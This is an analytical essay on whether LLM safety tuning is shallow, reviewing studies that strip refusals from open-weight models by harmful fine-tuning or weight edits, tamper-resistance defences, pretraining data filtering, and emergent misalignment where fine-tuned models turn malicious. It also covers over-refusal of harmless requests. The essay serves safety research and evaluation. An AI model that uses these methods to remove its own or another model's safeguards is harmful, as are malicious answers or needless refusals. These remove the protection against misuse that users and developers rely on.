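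TAR's obstruction was at least selective. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the TAR biosecurity model on economics, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Unlike SpecDef, which slows training on everything, TAR must have changed something specific to how the model handles hazardous subjects, although this doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge.

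Further experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR and RepNoise had suppressed harmful information, although both defences had been described as removing it. They fine-tuned the TAR model on the data that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to preserve its ordinary abilities, which shouldn't have taught it any hazardous biology. Its score on questions about hazardous biology largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions.

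A finding that safety tuning is hard to undo therefore needs the same scrutiny as a finding that it is easy to undo. Before treating the difficulty as a sign of deep alignment, researchers would have to show that it persists with a different optimiser, that unrelated training doesn't bring the old behaviour back, and that the model can still learn other things at normal speed. TAR meets only the last condition. Casper and colleagues cite models that withstood thousands of training steps, but the models' developers had filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data, so an attacker had to teach the models something they had never learned.

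## Knowledge and propensity: why missing knowledge costs more to restore

The best-known models with filtered pretraining data come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch and removed text about hazardous biology from the training data for some of them. They wanted to know how much more fine-tuning a model needs to learn knowledge it never had than to recover knowledge that a safeguard has only suppressed.

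Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. The looser filter worked the same way in the main phase. In the final phase, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

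The usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models' general abilities did not noticeably decline.

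The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that the knowledge was really absent. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the missing subjects quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Similar fine-tuning had already undone TAR and RepNoise.

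Filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Someone who has the right documents may therefore not need to fine-tune the model, though they could also read the documents themselves.

### What the attack cost

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of what the model saw in pretraining. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, which puts a single run on all the weights at about 10 GPU-hours, or $50. If each run took 17 hours, the price would still be only $170.

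Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. They also say that nobody understands how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data. If they are right that data is the bottleneck, a count of steps or GPU-hours leaves out most of the cost of restoring missing knowledge.

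Researchers also dispute how much of the measured resistance comes from missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse without changing the knowledge in either model.

### Filtering did little for refusal

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* contains the result that matters most for safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues took two assistants with 1.7 billion weights from another research group, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning than the other, and it was much easier to make compliant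 with a prompt that contained examples of compliant answers.

This experiment used small models and, like *TamperBench*, attacks long enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it found no protection comparable to what filtering gave against hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data protects against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities. Knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A propensity, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, takes no precise knowledge, and a model can acquire it without reading many examples of it.

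If a body of knowledge consists of 10,000 unrelated facts, and a model that has never seen them needs 20 bits to encode each one, an attacker has to supply about 200,000 bits, because no fact helps the model predict another. But whether to comply with harmful requests could, in the simplest case, be a single one-bit choice that applies to every request. Ten examples of compliance can therefore change a model's answers to hundreds of other requests.

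Real knowledge is less scattered than this, and a model can sometimes use the remaining text to work out what a filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) with small models that learned about invented drugs and their effects. They deleted every text that answered a harmful question but kept harmless statements of the same facts. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests that called for them. Deleting the harmless statements as well brought this close to zero but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

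In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. That ratio measures how much the filter removed, and restoring the knowledge took far less computing than it suggests. Restoring it still took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method used as a baseline for TAR.

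Rathi and Radford also found that filtering made one propensity, refusing medical questions, easier to teach. They trained their models to refuse these questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more other requests. They think the filtered model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way because most of its words also appear in other contexts, which may be why filtering for toxicity has had different results.

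### Safety taught during pretraining

Teaching good behaviour early might protect refusals even if removing harmful text doesn't. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their models behaved better. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models trained on these from the start followed the intended principles more closely, and chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models trained on them only near the end. The latter resisted jailbreak prompts at least as well. Early teaching can therefore have a larger effect on behaviour,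 but these tests involved no further training, so they provide little evidence about how hard the effect is to undo.

Most of the evidence for durability comes from tests that use harmless fine-tuning. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. The group that made SafeLM had also trained the two assistants in the *Deep Ignorance* appendix. Its pretraining data included harmful web pages rewritten as safe text, refusals and moral lessons. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, SafeLM kept most of its refusals, while a conventionally pretrained model with the same safety tuning lost many of them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also tests durability by fine-tuning for one pass through mathematics problems.

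Shang and colleagues then used SafeLM to correct a conventionally pretrained model's answers token by token. After the mathematics training, attacks on the corrected model succeeded 5.0 percentage points more often than before, compared with an increase of 11.6 points for a model with safety tuning alone. The corrected model also averaged 48% on three tests of general ability, against SafeLM's 27%. Resistance to accidental damage apparently doesn't have to come from a model's own pretraining.

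Deliberate attacks are much harder to resist. Li and colleagues inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of the pretraining text, so their 1.7-billion-weight model was trained to judge each passage throughout 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time, compared with more than 75% for both SafeLM and a conventionally pretrained model. But the 7% result assumed that a company controlled the model, mixed a few of its own safety examples into the customer's data, and changed the prompt format so that the model began with a verdict. Anyone with the weights can leave out those last two measures, and without them attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time.

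This is the closest test so far of whether a safety habit learned in pretraining withstands harmful fine-tuning, and it supports O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. But the test doesn't measure reversal cost, so the habit may have taken somewhat longer to remove than ordinary refusals do.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated knowledge from propensity within one model. Midtraining continues pretraining on selected documents before post-training begins. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model obeyed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers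 repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that chose profit over the charter, obedience fell to 13%.

In conversation, the second model still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and endorsed them about as often as the first. A few examples had changed its behavior with almost no effect on its knowledge. The comparison puts midtraining at a slight disadvantage, because the other 8,028 examples fitted either motive and only the 164 indicated which to follow. The experiment therefore shows how easily fine-tuning can determine which motive a model acts on, but it is less informative about removing a motive that earlier fine-tuning had already reinforced.

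### The ceiling on what an attacker pays

There is a limit to how much any safeguard can cost an attacker. Someone who wants a capable model that behaves in a certain way doesn't have to start from the safeguarded one. If a comparable model without the safeguard exists, the attacker can teach that model the behaviour. The cheaper of the two routes costs

$$\min\{R(\theta),\ A+T\}$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the reversal cost of the safeguarded model, $A$ is the cost of getting a comparable model that has neither the safeguard nor the behaviour, and $T$ is the cost of teaching it the behaviour. Developers often publish a base model alongside the assistant they made from it, and then $A$ is close to zero. If there is no comparable model, the attacker would have to pretrain one, and $A$ is enormous.

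For compliance, $T$ is small because compliance is easy to teach. LIMA turned a base model into a general assistant with 1,000 examples, and an assistant that already answers every other kind of request would probably need far fewer to start answering harmful ones. Even if a developer used ten times as much safety data, or retrained every layer to reason about harm, an attacker with access to the base model would still need only about 1,000 examples to train an assistant like LIMA that complies with harmful requests.

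This version of the argument is weaker for recent models. A base model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples can't replace an assistant whose developer spent months training it to reason and write software, so the attacker would have to reproduce that work or give up the abilities. For such assistants, the base model gives only a loose upper bound on the effort of reversal. The low value of $T$ still matters because the attacker can teach compliance to the finished assistant directly, unless something in the model obstructs the training. If safety tuning left an old tendency to comply in place, reversal might take even less training, and the difference would be the savings discussed earlier.

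A safeguard that obstructs training can push $R(\theta)$ above $T$. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models of up to about 1 billion weights on text with most of the medicine filtered out. At regular intervals, they also trained some of the models to predict medical text badly. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. The one also trained to predict badly needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, though neither had learned much medicine beforehand. An attacker who had both models would use the one that was easier to teach, so the ceiling limits how much training an attacker needs, not how resistant a particular model can be.

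The most training an attacker would need to restore missing knowledge is probably far less than a full pretraining run, even though models acquire their knowledge in pretraining. Pretraining has to teach a model grammar, general science and thousands of subjects that the attacker doesn't care about. A filtered model already has nearly all of this, so the attacker has to supply only the missing part. The table compares the size of the attacks with the amount of pretraining.

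| Study | Missing knowledge | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, filtered | About 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, filtered and suppressed | About 21 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 315 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

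The shares differ by a factor of almost 1,000, partly because the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, and they reported the length of the whole attack. Maiwald and colleagues worked with models that predict protein sequences instead of text. For their largest model, which has 3 billion weights, recovery took less than $80 of computing. They left out the cost of finding the data, which they consider small in their field, so the bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for may not exist in every field.

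It isn't clear whether the ceiling rises with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, because they had lost more from filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. A difference in method may partly explain the disagreement, since Rathi and Radford increased the amount of pretraining with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues kept it fixed. None of the models in the table has more than 7 billion weights.

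Removing refusal takes far fewer tokens, relative to pretraining, than any of these. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 7B Chat used about one token for every 270 million of the 2 trillion in Meta's pretraining, at 150 tokens per example and counting repeats. The smallest attack in the table used one for every 200,000 pretraining tokens.

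## Does cheap reversal show shallow alignment?

The argument from cheap reversal to shallow alignment needs three premises:

1. Refusal stands for alignment as a whole, so a model that has lost its refusals has lost its alignment.
2. Undoing refusal training costs little compared with a suitable baseline.
3. If a change is cheap to undo, it was a small change.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

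### Whether refusal stands for alignment

An aligned assistant should also be truthful, follow instructions and avoid working against its users. If refusal indicated all of these qualities, removing refusals should remove them too. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusals from six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in two ways. One was jailbreak-tuning, which Murphy and colleagues had used on commercial models, and the other was a direct edit to the weights that involves no training. Each method removed more refusals than the other on three of the models.

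The side effects differed far more. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 13.4%, and the edit lowered it by 2.2%. When the models summarised long dialogues, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41 percentage points on average, while the edit reduced it by about 2 points. The contrast is especially clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where the edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 10% but left the score for following precise instructions at 80%. Fine-tuning cut refusals to 25% and the instruction score to 31%.

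Models learn both to refuse and to follow instructions in post-training, but the edited Llama model lost its refusals and still followed instructions. The extra factual errors after fine-tuning must also come mostly from the fine-tuning itself, since the edited models lost about as many refusals without making those extra errors.

The edit does have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open-weight models with versions edited in this way to remove refusals. Each model read the same briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks and bet on whether each share would rise or fall. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove on this task. Even so, the edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Qwen also reported more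 confidence in its bets after the edit, and Gemma very slightly less. None of the models showed any skill at prediction.

This might mean that refusal shares some internal mechanisms with other dispositions, which would mildly support the first premise. But Fafuła compared only original and edited models. Without a third version with an equally large edit unrelated to refusal, we can't tell whether the extra optimism has anything to do with refusal.

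Work on emergent misalignment separates refusal from the rest of a model's character more clearly. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

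OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request and never trained it to refuse. When tested, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, including a serious one, suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to plainly harmful requests hardly changed. A model can therefore lack refusals without being malicious, and can give malicious answers while still refusing the requests it was trained to refuse.

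Safety training can limit how misaligned a model becomes when it is later trained to behave badly. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice, a version trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. But earlier safety training made no meaningful difference with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's character, like its refusals, is easy to change, so the argument that easy reversal shows shallow alignment can be applied to character too. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect responds, in ordinary text, mainly to quotations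 from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Pretraining may have given the model many characters, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to switch between them, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

Changing a model's character seems to take more data than removing its refusals, which takes 10 to 100 harmful examples. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was wrong (1,500 examples) or three quarters of the code was insecure (4,500). The true difference may be smaller, because the good examples in these datasets probably counteracted the bad ones and the researchers weren't looking for the smallest dataset that would cause misalignment. The length of training also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*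 (2026), a model trained on insecure code had learned the coding task and was still aligned at step 8, but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 steps.

### Cheap compared with what

*LSSF* (2026) makes the common claim that guardrails are much easier to break than to build, because breaking them takes only a small amount of toxic data. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the developer used about 100,000 examples to build the guardrails, 10,000 times the ten used to break them. But the model may have needed far fewer than 100,000 to learn to refuse.

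In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred safety examples made the models substantially safer. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. The trained models complied with at most 2% of plainly harmful requests. If 256 safety examples can teach a model to refuse and 10 to 100 examples can undo that, teaching refusal takes about 3 to 26 times as many examples as removing it.

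These models learned a fairly crude form of refusal. On four harder sets of harmful requests, they complied with 21% and 16% on average. They also refused far too many harmless requests. The Llama model properly answered only about 40% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim trained it on explanations of the danger without the stock apology, it answered 60% to 71% of them but complied with slightly more harmful requests. Teaching a model to refuse therefore takes little data, and most of the developer's data may go into teaching it when to refuse.

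Restoring refusals takes even fewer examples than removing them. *Safety at One Shot* trained three assistants on 100 harmful examples and then on a single refusal for ten epochs. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
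| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten refusals, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. They had chosen the single refusal from 256 candidates, and the choice made some difference. On Llama 2 7B Chat, compliance was between 0.6% and 16.4% with refusals about particular subjects, and 0.3% or less with general ones.

Harmful fine-tuning took 100 examples, and a single example reversed it. If easy reversal proves that a change was shallow, harmful fine-tuning must be even shallower than safety tuning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because all these models had already been through safety tuning and may have been relearning something they still stored. The main tests also didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had learned to refuse anything suspicious would have passed. Kim and Kim's results suggest that training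 on stock refusals encourages models to refuse in this way.

*Safety at One Shot* also suggests why one example can have such a large effect. The gradient from a single general refusal lay largely in the same directions as the average gradient from all 256, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so further refusals would mostly repeat the effect of the first. If harmful examples are as repetitive, ten are enough because they all train the same simple change, and the small number needed is weak evidence of how well the model had learned to refuse.

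Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse too. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had mostly stopped being malicious, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

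Rao and colleagues doubt that such quick recoveries mean much. Their misaligned Qwen model recovered within 40 examples and then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparent speed of recovery largely disappears when lengths match, although the results they describe are more about the resistance to the second attempt. They tested only one model, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two other papers that found ways to re-align a model quickly, so I would not dismiss the effect on this evidence alone.

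The remaining baseline is a habit unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and also did the reverse. In both directions the models soon returned to their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted, just as they had with safe and unsafe answers. So quick reversal isn't unique to safety. The experiment can't show which habit disappears faster, though, because the learning rate was higher for the reviews, at least for some models.

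A supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis could accept all these comparisons and reply that fine-tuning never changes a model very much, so every habit it teaches is shallow and easy to undo. But then habits learned in pretraining would be expected to last longer. In the one close test of this, Li and colleagues taught a model to judge passages during pretraining, and that habit also failed to protect the model from an attacker with full control of it.

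### Whether a small cost means a small change

Several findings about the inside of models support the third premise. Safety tuning has its largest effect on the first few tokens, and refusal can depend on a small share of the weights. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites further studies with similar results. One traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Another attributed more than 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons, and a third found that a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. If so little of a model controls refusal, safety tuning would seem to have changed very little.

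However, a small part of a model can control a large mechanism, as in the imaginary model where changing one weight could switch off a detailed analysis of harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws a similar distinction for real models. Finding refusal in a few components suggests that some refusal behaviour is modular, but it doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

The traces that Huang and colleagues found after reversal count against the premise more directly. Longer safety training left a larger trace in the probabilities of the safe answers, but it didn't make the safe behavior last noticeably longer during reversal.

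Training on film reviews also left a trace that grew with the length of training, but most of it was there after the first 128 steps. In one set of runs, the average log probability of positive reviews was −3.000 before any of this training, −2.893 after 128 steps and reversal, and −2.874 after 1,024 steps and reversal. Training on bad advice always left a trace too, but it didn't grow steadily with longer training. These results show that a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state, but they only measure changes in the probability of particular answers, so they don't show that longer training built a more elaborate mechanism.

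A model's internals can also change before its behaviour does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed datasets, the feature associated with dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A researcher who counted examples until the behaviour changed would have missed this internal change.

Training can remove refusal without pushing against it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested harmless fine-tuning that avoids the examples whose gradients conflict most with safety. In one case this lowered compliance with harmful requests after training from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the model still answered more than half of them. The paper concludes that general drift in the weights is enough to disrupt refusal. If so, fine-tuning may remove refusals less by reversing safety tuning than by changing other parts of the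 model that refusal depends on. Both simple and elaborate mechanisms can be fragile in this way.

Other evidence leaves it uncertain whether more alignment makes reversal harder or easier. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, it could make reversal easier. In *TamperBench*, post-training left some lasting resistance in one model family but not in another. I see little basis for judging the size of a change by how hard it is to undo.

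### A normalised measure

Reversal cost would be more informative alongside a measure of how easily the same kind of model learns the opposite behaviour. One candidate is the ratio

$$N=\frac{R(\theta_{\text{safe}})}{I(\theta_{\text{plain}})}$$

Here $R(\theta_{\text{safe}})$ is the cost of making a safety-tuned model comply with harmful requests. $I(\theta_{\text{plain}})$ is the cost of teaching refusal to a matched model that had the same pretraining and post-training except for the safety tuning. Both costs should use the same unit and mirrored thresholds. For example, the safety-tuned model might go from 95% refusals to 5%, and the matched model from 5% to 95%. Teaching the matched model to comply would not be a useful baseline, because an assistant without safety tuning mostly complies already and the cost would be close to zero.

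The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Examples to remove refusal | Examples to teach refusal to the matched model | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| B | 20 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| C | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |

Safety tuning is equally easy to undo in models A and B, but this means something different in each. Model A learns to refuse about as easily as it learns to comply, so the easy reversal may only show that it learns quickly. In model B, refusal is 100 times easier to remove than to teach. Something favours compliance, perhaps an old tendency that safety tuning left in place, and this is the pattern to expect if alignment is shallow. Model C looks 20 times as resistant to reversal as model A, but only because it learns more slowly in both directions, as a model would if a defence like SpecDef obstructed all training.

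The two tasks also have to be equally demanding. Suppose the matched version of model A needs 25 examples to learn to refuse indiscriminately, but 500 to learn to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones that sound similar. Using 500 instead of 25 lowers $N$ from 0.8 to 0.04, even though the safety-tuned model is unchanged. A fair test could make the attack selective too, for instance by requiring it to restore answers about one kind of harm and leave the other refusals intact.

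Kim and Kim used 256 examples to teach refusals, and 10 to 100 examples can remove them, so the ratio of removal to teaching is 0.04 to 0.4. This ratio is rough, because the figures come from different models and the 256 examples taught a cruder refusal than commercial assistants have. Fewer examples might also be enough for either task, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

Even a careful measurement of $N$ would show only how much the two costs differ, not how much safety tuning changed the model. Researchers could test whether reversal cost depends on the amount of safety tuning by giving copies of model A ten times as much tuning and measuring $N$ again. If $N$ rose from 0.8 to 8, reversal cost would have grown in proportion to the tuning, at least in that model. If $N$ stayed at 0.8, that would cast doubt on the third premise.

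### Who draws which conclusion

Li and colleagues conclude from empirical and theoretical evidence that post-training alignment is "fundamentally shallow." They cite the ten-example attack, the concentration of safety tuning in the first few tokens, the small number of neurons involved, the single internal direction that can control refusal, and the theory of elasticity. The case is strongest when these are taken together, because very different methods seem to lead to the same conclusion, and it would still hold if any one of them were discounted.

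This view implies that an unmodified model's good behaviour depends on a thin layer of control, which unusual inputs might get past. There is some evidence for this, since supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer can get past refusals without changing the weights. But that evidence comes from testing prompts, which is also the direct way to learn how an unmodified model handles unusual inputs. Measuring how much retraining it takes to undo the safety tuning adds little.

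Wang and colleagues are closer to the view that models are simply steerable. They describe emergently misaligned models as easy to re-align, even with data from an unrelated subject, and Huang and colleagues describe aligned and misaligned states as equally unstable. The strongest argument for this view is that it explains all the comparisons, including the film reviews, without assuming anything special about safety. However, Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Huang and colleagues warn that a model that seems to have recovered may quickly become misaligned again, and that durable alignment may need more than a surface-level change.

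If models are steerable, easy reversal is no reason to think worse of a model that nobody retrains. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so how easily they could be changed doesn't affect how it behaves today. Easy reversal does matter when the developer trains the model further, because the developer would need to repeat the safety tests each time.

The view that reversal cost concerns only misuse is more often assumed than stated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses resistance to harmful fine-tuning as part of making open-weight models safer, and calls for tests of the harm such models could do after malicious fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls fine-tuned safety behaviour shallow, but focuses on who should have access to a model. Neither argues that reversal cost concerns only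 misuse.

The best argument for the misuse view is that reversal cost depends on the attacker as well as the model. When someone publishes a better attack, the measured cost falls, even though the model and its alignment haven't changed. On this view, the cost is useful for deciding whether to release weights, but it isn't evidence about a model that nobody tampers with. That evidence would have to come from the model's behaviour and internal workings. However, "misuse" is too narrow a word for the risk, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on 100 harmless examples can unintentionally remove many of its refusals.
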